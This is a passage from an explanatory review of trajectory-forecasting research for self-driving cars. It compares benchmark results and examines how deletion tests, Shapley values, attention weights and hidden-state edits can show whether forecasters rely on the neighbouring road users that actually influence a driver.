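The ranking depends on which column is used. A single ModeSeq model has the lowest soft mAP but also the lowest average error. Combining several copies raised its soft mAP by 0.025 but made its closest candidates less accurate. On the validation data, replacing QCNet's decoder with ModeSeq's raised a single model's soft mAP by only 0.005. Comparing a new single model with an existing ensemble could therefore easily hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. MTR v3's lead doesn't show how much lidar contributes, because the networks differ too.

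Single models have since improved only a little. Luo and colleagues used a general-purpose language model to describe the camera images, including details such as turn signals and emergency vehicles, and gave these descriptions to Wayformer. Its soft mAP on the validation data rose from 0.446 to 0.457, about level with ModeSeq's 0.456. Wayformer's published score was 0.425, so most of the improvement over that score came from Luo and colleagues' reproduction of the 2022 model rather than from the descriptions.

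Scores on the interaction track are much lower, since both trajectories in a joint candidate must match. Zhou and colleagues report 2025 results in which their Parallel ModeSeq had a soft mAP of 0.298, ahead of IMPACT with 0.272. An ensemble of BeTop models scored 0.257, *RetroMotion* 0.256 and Waymo's recurrent baseline 0.069. Parallel ModeSeq also had the lowest endpoint error, 1.69 metres against 2.27 for IMPACT, so its lead does not come from better confidence scores alone.

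On the nuScenes test data, the average error of the best of five candidates has fallen from 1.42 metres for GOHOME, a 2022 model, to 1.14 for LMFormer and SemanticFormer. The endpoint error of the most probable candidate has improved less consistently. It is 6.99 metres for GOHOME, 6.85 for LMFormer and 6.18 for CASPNet v2, although CASPNet v2 has a slightly higher best-of-five average error than LMFormer. These figures come from Yadav and colleagues' 2025 comparison, in which no model leads on every measure.

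Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards still accept entries, according to its *Challenges* page. Waymo keeps the true futures in the test data hidden and allows each team only three submissions in 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

### What the averages hide

Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type of agent shows large differences behind the overall scores. The standard-track figures are for the ModeSeq ensemble, and the interaction figures are for Parallel ModeSeq:

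| Type of agent | Standard track, soft mAP | Standard track, missed | Interaction track, soft mAP | Interaction track, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.518 | 11.3% | 0.411 | 28.4% |
| Pedestrian | 0.478 | 7.8% | 0.306 | 36.0% |
| Cyclist | 0.425 | 17.1% | 0.177 | 49.0% |

On the interaction track, a pair that includes a cyclist counts under "cyclist". Such pairs make up only 7.6% of the track's validation scenes but a third of the final score, because each category is weighted equally. Without equal weighting, the best model of 2025 could miss half of them with little effect on its average score.

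The scoring has no similar correction for whether a neighbour affected the target. If the target brakes behind another vehicle, its path goes into the same "straight" bucket as a drive along an empty road. Ettinger and colleagues estimated how common strong interactions are by comparing forecasts for one agent before and after revealing another agent's true future. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the interaction data and 48% in the standard data.

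Their recurrent network also benefited more from neighbours in the interactive scenes. Giving it neighbours as well as the map reduced its average error for vehicles by 12% on the standard track and by 17%, from 2.94 to 2.45 metres, on the interaction track. Neighbours alone were slightly more useful than the map alone on the interaction track, the reverse of the result on the standard track. A forecaster that handles neighbours badly is therefore penalised less on the standard track than in scenes where neighbours matter most.

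Luo and colleagues looked separately at the tenth of Waymo scenes in which Wayformer had the highest error. Its soft mAP there was 0.305, compared with 0.446 overall. The camera descriptions reduced the average error by 8% in these scenes and by 2% across the whole set. Some of that extra gain is expected because they chose the scenes by Wayformer's errors, so another model would probably do better on some of them by chance.

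An average error also combines different kinds of mistakes. Yadav and colleagues examined LMFormer's worst forecasts and found some in which a candidate followed the true route at the wrong speed. They recommend scoring route and speed separately. Waymo partly separates these errors by setting sideways and lengthways limits, but the published miss rate combines them.

Even a detailed breakdown of a forecaster's scores covers only the traffic in the dataset. Demmler and colleagues found top speeds of about 70 kilometres per hour in Argoverse 2, which concentrates on city centres, and about 150 in their own recordings, which include German motorways. Argoverse 2 also contains many more stationary agents than their recordings. QCNet did better on the dataset it was trained on than on the other.

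### Does Waymo's data match ordinary traffic?

Waymo's cars recorded the whole Waymo dataset, so every scene contains a Waymo car, and other agents appear only while its sensors can detect them. To check the data against an outside source, Zhang and colleagues filmed driverless taxis in Phoenix and Chandler from a helicopter in January 2023, then compared three kinds of behaviour with the Waymo recordings.

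Zhang and colleagues measured the time between one queued car setting off at traffic lights and the next. For human drivers following other human drivers, the Phoenix and Waymo data did not differ significantly. In Phoenix, robotaxis set off around two seconds after the human drivers ahead of them, a shorter gap than any in the Waymo data, but there were only seven such cases. They also compared the Waymo data with a 2005 study of three American junctions. The second car in the queue set off 2.89 seconds after the first in the Waymo data and 2.31 seconds after in the older study.

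Zhang and colleagues then compared how cars braked to a stop behind another vehicle and how robotaxis changed lanes. After correcting for measurement errors in the helicopter footage, they found that Phoenix manoeuvres differed more from Waymo manoeuvres, on average, than Waymo manoeuvres differed from one another. They conclude that the Waymo data contain too few short gaps and too little sharp braking.

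The Phoenix samples were small, with 38 stops and 13 lane changes. The reported significance is probably also overstated, because the test for stops treats 29,450 pairwise differences as independent even though they all involve the same 38 Phoenix recordings.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about naming a cause. The Waymo recordings date from before 2021, and the company has changed its driving software since. The recordings also come from several cities, while the helicopter followed cars in one area on clear afternoons. Waymo's offline processing may also contribute, because it smooths each track and could make an abrupt stop look more gradual. A forecaster trained and tested on such tracks might then underestimate hard braking without getting a worse score.

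Much of this evidence concerns how robotaxis drive, whereas a forecaster mostly has to predict people. The direct comparison of human drivers in the two datasets found no clear difference, but it covered only how they set off from a traffic light. How well the Waymo data represent human braking and lane changes is largely untested.

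## What it means to rely on an input

A benchmark score doesn't show why a forecast was accurate. When a cyclist is at a junction, a forecaster might predict that an approaching car will wait because it has learned that drivers let cyclists through, or because most drivers slow down at that junction anyway. To find out whether a model relies on neighbouring road users, researchers delete them from the input, alter them or examine the network's internal values. These tests measure different things, so a model can appear to rely on neighbours in one test but not in another.

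### Five meanings of "the model uses its neighbours"

| What the claim can mean | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The attention weight on the neighbours is high | Read the weights |
| The output changes without them | Delete them from the input and compare the forecasts |
| Accuracy falls without them | Delete them and compare the errors |
| A model trained without them is worse | Train a second model that never receives them |
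| The model responds to the agents that truly influence the target | Find out who influenced the driver, and compare |

Each claim in the table can be true while the one below it is false.

An input can receive high attention without affecting the output. If a layer attends only to neighbours and a parked van is the only neighbour, the van gets all the attention weight. But if its value vector is zero, deleting the van leaves the forecast unchanged.

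An input can change a forecast without changing its accuracy. Suppose the target ends up 50 metres ahead, and the model predicts 48 metres with a cyclist in the scene and 52 metres without. The cyclist shifts the forecast by four metres, but the error is two metres either way.

Removing an input can make a trained model less accurate even if a model retrained without that input would be just as accurate as the original. For example, a model might learn to infer where the lanes run from the tracks of other cars, so its error would rise if those cars were removed from its input. A second model trained without the cars would have to learn the lanes from the map, and it might match the first model's original accuracy.

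A model trained without neighbouring road users can make worse forecasts even when those neighbours don't influence the target vehicle. For example, a car in the next lane may brake for the same red light as the target when the light's state is missing from the data. The neighbour's braking helps the model predict the target's, but the target's driver is reacting to the light and would brake without the other car.

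Retraining a model without an input shows how much useful information that input adds to the rest of the data, while deleting the input from a finished model shows how much that model depends on it. Demmler, Tamke and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention*, retrained a network on Argoverse 2 after removing some of the links that carry information between lanes, agents and moments in a track. Their score adds (1 − c)² to the endpoint error, where c is the confidence in the best candidate. The network scored 2.23 with all the links, 2.26 or 2.27 without one type of link, and 2.39 without four types. The retrained networks could largely make up for a single missing type, but these scores don't show how much the original network depended on each link, because nobody deleted the links from it after training.

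For safety, the most important question is whether the model responds to the agents that influence the target. It is also the hardest to test, because a recording doesn't show what a driver was reacting to. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked people to watch Waymo scenes and mark every agent whose presence would affect a human driver's behaviour. The paper calls the marked agents *causal agents*.

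Another approach is to change the scene and judge whether the model's predictions respond sensibly. In *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2022), Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues rerouted a cyclist in a nuScenes scene across the target's path and removed the vehicle ahead of the target. Eight of the model's ten predicted trajectories then slowed sharply and two turned right. When the vehicle ahead was left in place, the trajectories were less cautious and followed it. The altered scene has no recorded trajectory to compare with the predictions, so this test can show whether a response is plausible but not whether it is accurate.

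### Dividing the credit among neighbours

One neighbour's effect on the forecast often depends on which others are present. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a payout among players whose contributions depend on each other. Makansi and colleagues adapted them to forecasting by treating each neighbour and the target's own past as players, and the forecast's error as the payout.

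Let N be the set of n inputs, and v(S) the error when the model receives only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in error when i is added to S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in error from adding i, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

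In an example scene with two neighbours, A and B, the model always receives the target's own past, so credit is divided only between the neighbours. The error is 2.0 with no neighbours, 1.2 with A alone, 2.1 with B alone and 1.5 with both.

| Order of arrival | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8 | 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3 |
| B, then A | 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6 | 2.1 − 2.0 = +0.1 |
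| Average | −0.7 | +0.2 |

A lowers the error by 0.7 and B raises it by 0.2. These changes add up to −0.5, the error with both neighbours minus the error with neither. Jost and colleagues call a neighbour like A a *Super Agent* and one like B a *Confounding Agent*. They mostly use negative log-likelihood (NLL) as the error.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes one run of the model for every possible set of neighbours, which means four runs for two neighbours and more than a million for twenty. Jost and colleagues therefore draw some orders at random, add the neighbours one by one in each order, and average the changes each neighbour makes. A hundred random orders of twenty neighbours take about 2,000 runs. Even so, they limited their Shapley analysis of Waymo's standard task to scenes with at most 24 agents to save computation.

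A model can be right to use a Confounding Agent. Suppose that with a cyclist alongside, nine drivers in ten turn late. A good model gives the late turn a probability of 0.9 if its input includes the cyclist and, say, 0.5 if it doesn't. Including the cyclist lowers the NLL from 0.69 to 0.11 when the driver turns late, but raises it to 2.30 when the driver turns promptly. The cyclist counts as a Confounding Agent in the scene with the prompt turn, even though using the cyclist lowers the average NLL from 0.69 to 0.33. A single scene's Shapley value therefore depends on luck as well as the quality of the model's reasoning.

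Makansi and colleagues suggest comparing real neighbours with an agent added from another scene or another moment, which cannot have influenced the target and should have a Shapley value near zero. If the real neighbours' values are no higher than the added agent's, as happened with the models they tested on nuScenes, the model gains little from the real neighbours.

They also caution against reading Shapley values as measures of causal influence. A value near zero may only mean that the model never learned to use a neighbour that does affect the target. A neighbour may also improve the forecast without affecting the target, because both respond to the same hidden cause, such as a red light that makes both cars brake.

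### Adding the most helpful neighbours first

An *insertion test* starts with no neighbours and adds them one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful according to their Shapley values. In the example above, the error starts at 2.0, falls to 1.2 when A is added and rises to 1.5 when B is added. Jost and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve when they tested Q-EANet on nuScenes. The lowest point of the curve is the model's error when it receives only its Super Agents.

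No real system could reach that point by this method, because the ranking depends on knowing the target's true future. This hindsight also makes a U shape likely even if the neighbours affect the error only at random. In any scene, some of them will happen to lower the error, and the test adds those first, so the shape alone doesn't prove that a model has learned to use the wrong neighbours. Comparisons are more informative, such as the one in Jost and colleagues' test, where the harmful neighbours raised the error much more in validation scenes than in training scenes. This suggests that the model had memorised irrelevant details of the training scenes.

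### Changes that cancel out

A simpler test deletes a whole group of neighbours and compares the average error before and after. But opposite changes can cancel out. If the error rises from 1 to 2 metres in one scene and falls from 2 to 1 in another, the average stays at 1.5 metres, although the deletion made a large difference to both forecasts. Roelofs and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

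Abs(Δ) = (1/n) Σ_i |minADE_i(altered) − minADE_i(original)|

Here n is the number of scenes, and minADE_i is the error of the closest candidate in scene i. In the two-scene example, Abs(Δ) is 1 metre. Abs(Δ) can also be much larger than the change in average error in practice. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted the non-causal agents from Waymo scenes, the average error of MultiPath++, a recurrent forecaster, rose by 0.02 metres, while Abs(Δ) was 0.14 metres.

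Abs(Δ) ignores the direction of a change in error, so it can't show whether a deletion made the forecast better or worse. It also includes random variation. PGP draws random vectors for its trajectories, so two runs on the same scene can differ even if nothing has been deleted. A fair test would subtract that difference. Researchers often give Abs(Δ) as a percentage of the original error, which makes accurate models look more sensitive. A change of 0.1 metres is 10% of an error of 1 metre but 25% of an error of 0.4 metres.

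Abs(Δ) can also miss large changes because it depends only on the candidate closest to the recorded path. Suppose the target went straight, and deleting some parked cars makes the model drop its right-turn candidate. The closest candidate stays the same, so Abs(Δ) is zero, but a planner would no longer be warned of a possible right turn.

To catch such changes, Roelofs and colleagues also compare the two sets of six trajectories directly. They draw both sets on a grid of half-metre squares and divide the number of squares that both sets cross by the number that either set crosses. If the original set crosses 300 squares, the new set crosses 280 and they share 240, the overlap is 240 / 340, or about 0.71. An overlap of 1 means the two sets cross exactly the same squares, and 0 means they share none.

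This measure needs no recorded future, but it doesn't account for speed or confidence. Like Waymo's miss rate, it would barely reflect whether the target waits a second for the cyclist before turning, because the target crosses almost the same squares either way.

Roelofs and colleagues tried a third measure, the distance between the two most similar trajectories in the old and new sets. It accounts for timing, but a single unchanged trajectory brings it close to zero, however much the other five change.

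With all these measures, a low score isn't always good. Stability counts in a model's favour only if the model still responds to the agents that matter, because a model that ignored every neighbour would also be perfectly stable when irrelevant agents disappeared. By the distance measure, Wayformer reacted least to the removal of non-causal agents, but also least to the removal of causal ones.

### Pedestrians, queues and parked cars

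Roelofs and colleagues point out a weakness of deleting one agent at a time. If two pedestrians are blocking a car's path, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still blocks the path. Suppose the forecast error is 3 metres with neither pedestrian and 1 metre with one or both. Deleting them separately suggests that neither matters, while deleting both raises the error by 2 metres. Shapley values handle this case better because they average each pedestrian's effect over both orders in which the two can be added. The first one added lowers the error by 2 metres and the second changes nothing, so each has a value of −1 metre.

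If the first car in a queue of five brakes, the cars behind it brake in turn, and eventually so does the driver behind the queue. Roelofs and colleagues told their labellers not to trace such chains, so only the car directly ahead would count as causal. But a forecaster that uses the first car's braking may predict the slowdown several seconds early. Under these labels, that model is relying on a non-causal agent, whereas a Shapley value would assign credit to the first car if including it improved the forecast.

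Deleting the first car from the data also leaves the other four unchanged, perhaps already slowing for a car that is no longer there. They might have kept moving if the first car had never been there. The recorded future is therefore no longer a reliable answer for the edited scene, even though it is still used as the label.

Reliance on parked cars, which can reveal the edge of the road without influencing anyone, is also hard to judge. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that their model gave considerable importance to vehicles and pedestrians that merely marked the edge of the road, and suggest this is because their map contained only lane centrelines. Using parked cars this way is sensible when the map lacks road edges, but it is a weakness when the map includes them, because the forecast may go wrong on an empty street. In one of Roelofs and colleagues' examples, some of the predicted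 paths turned right in the middle of a straight road once the non-causal agents were removed, even though the map was detailed.

A deletion test gives the same result in both cases. Telling them apart would require repeating the test with and without road edges in the map, retraining the model each time.

### What deletion does to a scene

In any deletion test, the edited scene may be unlike anything in the training data. A busy city junction, for example, is rarely empty of other road users. If the forecast gets worse, the model may have depended on the missing agents, or it may handle unfamiliar scenes badly. Roelofs and colleagues found that models became less stable as more agents were removed, which fits both explanations. As a partial check, they compared removing all causal agents with removing an equal number of randomly chosen non-causal ones. This controls for the number of missing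 agents but not for their position, and causal agents tend to be closer.

Shapley values are more vulnerable to this problem than a single deletion is, because they average over many scenes with inputs removed. Even in the two-pedestrian example, they depend on how the model behaves when both pedestrians are removed.

The method of deletion also matters. In a target-centred frame, setting a neighbour's coordinates to zero places a stationary object on top of the target instead of removing the neighbour. Roelofs and colleagues instead marked the neighbour's measurements as invalid at every time step and checked that each model ignored all data marked this way. Makansi and colleagues cut the link between the neighbour and the target. They couldn't remove the target's own past this way, so they replaced it with the track of a stationary agent.

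Deletion may also be the wrong way to measure the strength of an influence. Makansi and colleagues cite an argument by Janzing and others that one should replace an input with a random one instead. The two methods can give different results in an attention layer. Suppose the layer attends only to two pedestrians who have identical keys and values, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If one is deleted, the other gets a weight of 1 and the output stays the same. If the first is instead replaced by a random pedestrian with a different key and value, the output changes. Replacement can therefore reveal that a pedestrian's data affect the forecast even when the model can manage without that pedestrian.

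Makansi and colleagues tried both methods on basketball tracking data and reached the same conclusions with each, though deletion needed fewer runs. The result may not carry over to traffic, because the number of road users varies widely, while a basketball game always has ten players and a ball. The path of a car taken at random from another scene might also run through a building.

### Can attention weights explain a forecast?

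Attention weights are easy to read and need no extra runs, so researchers often present them as explanations. Demmler, Tamke and colleagues show a car waiting for two pedestrians to cross, with the highest weight on the one who is directly in the car's path and will clear it last. They take this as a sign that the forecast takes that pedestrian into account. It may well do so, but they didn't remove the pedestrian from the input to see whether the forecast changed.

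*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a language model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the weights a model uses may still matter, even if others would have worked. Kadem and Zheng distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to people, from a *faithful* one, which correctly predicts what happens when parts of the input or the model change. They conclude that attention weights are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers have to test by intervening.

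Lane tokens in a forecaster can carry information about traffic, so a target that places a high attention weight on a lane and a low one on a cyclist may still receive information about the cyclist through the lane token. This is another reason to be cautious about using attention weights to measure reliance.

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues used nuScenes to compare attention with GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the smallest set of links that preserves a model's prediction. They first removed the links that each method rated as important and counted how often the prediction changed. They then kept only those links and counted again. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change often in the first test and rarely in the second.

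| Method | Links rated important | Prediction changed without them | Prediction changed with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Attention | 36% | 57% | 96% |

Attention does better on the first test, but it marks almost twice as many links as important, so its test removes more of the scene. Both methods do badly in the last column because the links they rated as important were almost never enough to reproduce the forecast. However, the formula counts a prediction as unchanged only if it equals the original, which is a very strict standard for a trajectory.

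The same study shows that one forecast may need several explanations. At a T-junction, GNNExplainer rated pedestrians crossing the road as most important for the candidate that turned right, but the surrounding cars became more important for the candidate that went straight on. A single set of weights for the whole forecast can hide this difference.

Training can make attention more faithful. *Attention entropy* measures how evenly a model spreads its attention weights, and penalising high entropy during training pushes the weight onto a few agents. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that attention gave the most faithful explanations of the methods tested when models were trained with this penalty. Without it, GNNExplainer did better. These networks coordinate groups of agents and don't forecast traffic, so nobody knows yet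 whether the penalty would help a motion forecaster.

### Reading and editing internal features

Researchers can also study the *hidden states* of a network, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on. In *Words in Motion* (2024), Tas and Wagner did this for several transformer forecasters. Wagner extended the work in his dissertation, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, which he defended in December 2025.

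They first used *linear probes*, one-layer classifiers that try to identify a feature from the hidden states without changing the forecaster. On Waymo data, a probe put 94.5% of agents in the right one of four speed classes, which ranged from "backwards" to "high". Always guessing "low" would have been right for 62%. On Argoverse 2, the probe's accuracy was 75%, against 53% for always guessing "low". This success isn't surprising, because the probes read the part of the network that encodes past motion, and a track already reveals its speed. A probe also shows only that information is present, and later layers may not use it.

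To test whether they do, Tas and Wagner edited the hidden states. They compared the states for fast and slow agents, found the main direction in which they differ, and added it to the states of a new scene:

H_new = H + τV

V is the direction of the edit and τ sets its strength. Wagner got slightly more predictable effects by finding V with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses hidden states so that only a few features are active at a time. Setting τ to −50 then reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the feature changed the forecast.

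Wagner also used the method to correct for a change in driving style. He altered Waymo's validation data so that agents drove at about half their recorded speed, which raised the forecaster's average error to 3.27 metres. Adding the speed vector with τ at −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres without retraining. Wagner knew the size of the slowdown in advance, but τ settings of −30 and −70 also reduced the error, to 1.69 and 1.81 metres.

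Editing a hidden state can have side effects. A strong push to the right made the model forecast that a left-turning car would stand still, and a large increase in speed gave a pedestrian an unrealistic path. An edited hidden state may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, which is also a problem with deleting agents from a scene.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to hidden states of a planner that works from camera images. These states combine the route, the car's past motion and visual evidence, so the features could include reactions to other road users.

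Tas and Wagner's features describe an agent's type and its own motion, not how a neighbour affects it. Finding a direction for "yields to a cyclist" would require pairs of scenes that differ in whether the driver yields but are otherwise alike. Speed labels can be computed from the tracks, but labelling yielding requires judging who influenced whom, which is also what makes causal agents hard to identify.

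## Do forecasters use the neighbours that matter?

At the junction, the approaching driver needs to consider the cyclist beside the car but not the van parked behind it. Three studies have tested whether trained forecasters make this distinction, with different results. In 2021, Makansi and colleagues found that models trained on nuScenes made no use of neighbours. A year later, Roelofs and colleagues found that models trained on Waymo data reacted to neighbours that had not influenced the target. In 2026, Jost and colleagues found that some neighbours improved a model's forecasts and others made them worse, and that retraining the same model changed which neighbours had each effect.

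### Models that ignored their neighbours

Makansi and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a recurrent forecaster from 2020. It merges all neighbours of one type, such as all pedestrians, into a single summary, which can blur two pedestrians who affect the target differently. They therefore also built a stronger version, Trajectron++Edge, with a separate link to each neighbour and a deeper network for reading past tracks. After training, they cut the links to all neighbours and measured the average error again, on nuScenes and on tracking data from professional basketball games:

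| Model | nuScenes, with neighbours | nuScenes, without | Basketball, with other players | Basketball, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 | 0.26 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

(The nuScenes errors come from a different set-up from the leaderboard's, where Trajectron++ has a best-of-five error of 1.88 metres.)

On nuScenes, the stronger version almost halved the error without using information about neighbours. On the basketball data, deleting the other players more than doubled its endpoint error, from 5.22 to 11.18. This kind of network can therefore learn interactions when the data contain many of them.

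The test with randomly added agents gave a consistent result. On nuScenes, the most helpful real neighbour in each scene helped the forecast no more on average than a random agent, even though picking the highest of several Shapley values favours the real neighbours.

Makansi and colleagues concluded that these models were "unable to reason about interactions" on the usual benchmarks. Their results support the narrower claim that neighbours made no difference to the models' average accuracy. If interactions matter in only one scene out of a hundred, a model could handle them well with little effect on its average.

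Earlier work on pedestrians had left the same ambiguity. Schöller and colleagues trained two pedestrian forecasters in three versions, with no neighbours, with the neighbours' past tracks, and with both their past and true future tracks. Both forecasters did worst with the past tracks alone. Even adding the true futures didn't make them more accurate than using no neighbours, and in one scene a model that had those futures still predicted a collision. Schöller and colleagues could not tell whether the interactions were unpredictable or just too weak on average to affect the error.

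Newer transformers do use neighbours on nuScenes, but only a little. When Jost and colleagues removed all neighbours, the average error of the best of ten candidate forecasts rose from 1.053 to 1.116 metres for Q-EANet and from 0.948 to 1.024 metres for LAformer. The 2021 result is therefore best read as a finding about the models of that time.

### Deleting the road users that did not matter

Roelofs and colleagues needed to know which agents were irrelevant, so they ran a large labelling effort on Waymo's validation data. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every agent that would influence a human driver in the Waymo car's position. They had instructions to include an agent if in doubt, and an agent counted as causal if even one of the five marked it.

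Despite these generous rules, only 13% of agents were causal on average. The average distance from the Waymo car was 28 metres for causal agents and 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians, perhaps because they share the road with cars, while many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

The labels exist only for the Waymo car, so that car is the target in every test. Roelofs and colleagues deleted different groups of agents and measured how much the error changed in each scene, ignoring the direction of the change. The table gives this change as a percentage of the model's original error. Some models learned to forecast only the Waymo car and others learned to forecast every agent:

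| Model | All non-causal agents deleted | As many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | All causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, Waymo car only | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Scene Transformer, Waymo car only | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
| Wayformer, Waymo car only | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |
| MultiPath++, all agents | 25.1% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 26.6% | 8.2% | 29.7% |
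| Scene Transformer, all agents, joint | 34.5% | 10.3% | 42.0% |

The first column shows the study's best-known result. Deleting agents that people had judged irrelevant changed the error by 25–38%, almost as much as deleting the ones that mattered. The middle column is less alarming because, when equal numbers of agents were deleted, the models reacted roughly two to four times as strongly to causal agents as to non-causal ones.

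The effect on average accuracy is also smaller than the percentages suggest. Deleting all non-causal agents raised the average error by only one to five centimetres, because lower errors in some scenes offset most of the increase in others. In most scenes the error changed by less than ten centimetres, but the main concern for a safety engineer is the few scenes where it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight metres.

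Deleting the non-causal agents improved MultiPath++'s forecasts in 43% of scenes. About half would improve if deletion only shifted the forecasts in random directions, though Roelofs and colleagues call the result surprising. Deleting the smaller number of non-causal agents improved the forecasts in 49.6% of scenes, close to the half expected from random shifts. Even deleting the causal agents improved them in 42.7% of scenes. In some of those scenes, the driver probably reacted less to the causal agents than drivers usually do, so a forecast that assumed the usual reaction was less accurate than one made without those agents.

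Sensitivity also depended on where the deleted agents were. When all of them were far away, Wayformer's predictions hardly changed, while Scene Transformer's often did. Roelofs and colleagues suspect this is due to Scene Transformer's shared coordinate frame, because distant agents have large coordinates in it, and large input values may have large effects.

### Are joint models more easily distracted?

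In the table, deleting non-causal agents affected the joint Scene Transformer more than the marginal version (34.5% against 26.6%). A joint forecaster might be expected to pick out the relevant neighbours better, because it must predict futures for all agents that fit together. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that modelling all agents together makes the network attend more to irrelevant ones.

However, the joint version also reacted more to the deletion of causal agents, by 42.0% against 29.7%. With equal numbers deleted, it reacted 4.1 times as strongly to causal agents as to non-causal ones, compared with 3.6 times for the marginal version. The joint model was more sensitive to neighbours in general and, if anything, separated the two groups slightly better. The small difference in ratios is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single architecture on a single dataset.

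### From a changed forecast to a spurious cue

Other researchers have taken the 2022 result as settled. *Beyond Simulation* (2025), which proposes tests for traffic simulators, cites it as showing that many forecasters are "overly sensitive to non-causal objects". Jost and colleagues likewise attribute the sensitivity to spurious correlations, meaning patterns that hold in the training data but fail elsewhere. Roelofs and colleagues were more careful and offered this as one hypothesis among several. The argument behind it has four steps:

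1. The deleted agents did not influence the target.
2. The target would therefore have driven the same way without them.
3. A forecaster that understood driving would make the same forecast with and without them.
4. The forecasts changed, so the models must have learned spurious cues.

The labels depend on human judgement, but ordinary disagreement between labellers is unlikely to explain shifts of 25% or more. Most causal agents were marked by all five labellers, but 24% were marked by only one, so a sixth labeller might find more. Good–Turing, a standard statistical method, estimates how many from the number of agents marked only once. With these figures, only about one in fifteen of a sixth labeller's marks would fall on an agent that nobody had marked before.

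All five labellers could still leave out the first car in a queue, because Roelofs and colleagues did not expect them to reason about chains of influence. Adding labellers would not fix a mistake they all make. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that such indirect effects are common in dense traffic, so some agents labelled "non-causal" did affect the target's path.

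Rahimi and colleagues' second objection is more damaging. The labellers judged agents one at a time, but the test deletes them all together. On a street with parked cars along both kerbs, removing any one car would not change how a driver behaves, so a labeller could reasonably mark none of them. Removing all of them leaves a wide, empty road, on which many drivers would go faster. The recorded path is then no longer the right answer for the edited scene, and a model that sensibly predicts a higher speed gets a worse score.

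Nobody can rerun real traffic with the cars removed, so Rahimi and colleagues used a simulator in which 8 to 18 pedestrians walk to their goals while avoiding each other. They found pedestrians whose individual removal left the target pedestrian's path unchanged, then removed several at once. When they removed more than two, the target often changed course or speed. This shows that agents with no individual effect can still matter as a group, although simulated pedestrians following a collision-avoidance rule are a poor stand-in for drivers. On Waymo's data, the full deletion removes 87% of all agents on average.

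Even where the true path would stay the same, the model might predict less accurately because the edited scene is unlike its training data. Larger deletions change the predictions more, which fits this explanation as well as it fits reliance on spurious cues.

Roelofs and colleagues' evidence on overfitting is also open to both interpretations. MultiPath++ reached its best validation error after 210,000 training steps. When they trained it to a million steps, it became more sensitive to the deletion of non-causal road users, and in one example its top forecast slowed down for no reason once the road was emptier. Either memorising accidental details of the training scenes or becoming worse at handling anything unusual could explain this behaviour. Comparing the edited scenes with real ones that are just as empty would help to distinguish these explanations.

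### Neighbours that inform without influencing

The third step, that a good forecaster would ignore agents without influence, is the weakest. An agent's track can help predict where the target will go even if the agent doesn't influence the target. At the junction, a car that turned into the side road twenty seconds earlier has no effect on the approaching driver, but its track still shows the line that cars take through the turn and how much they slow down.

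Some forecasters use such tracks deliberately. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of LAformer with other models, the original LaneGCN has an average error of 0.87 metres on the Argoverse test data. A version that also receives the paths of vehicles seen earlier at the target's location has an average error of 0.84 metres. On nuScenes, LAformer's best-of-five error was 1.19 metres, well above the 1.02 of Goal-LBP, which uses tracks observed near the target to estimate where it is heading. Liu and colleagues think those tracks may account for part of the gap. In *Tracing the Influence of Predecessors on Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Cheng and Yang (2023) apply a related idea to neighbours in the scene at the same time. They argue that people often watch someone ahead of them and partly copy what they do.

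A forecast may change when such agents are removed simply because the model has lost useful information. Whether the model should rely on them depends on how well the same cue would predict motion elsewhere. The tracks of cars that made the same turn are probably a good guide at most junctions, unlike the number of cars in a distant car park, which is Roelofs and colleagues' example of a spurious feature.

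They also propose a cue that falls between these two. The models may infer where the road runs from the positions of other cars, even though the input includes a detailed map. Their evidence is a handful of scenes in which forecasts broke traffic rules after the non-causal agents were removed. In one, the model predicted a very wide right turn, possibly because the stationary cars on the crossing road had shown where its edge was.

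Another of their tests bears on this hypothesis. They deleted every agent that stayed still during the scene, which removes parked cars as well as vehicles waiting in queues. If models needed stationary cars to find the road, the average error should rise:

| Model | Average error, metres | After deleting stationary agents |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++, Waymo car only | 0.376 | 0.387 |
| Wayformer, Waymo car only | 0.393 | 0.400 |
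| Scene Transformer, all agents, marginal | 0.305 | 0.291 |
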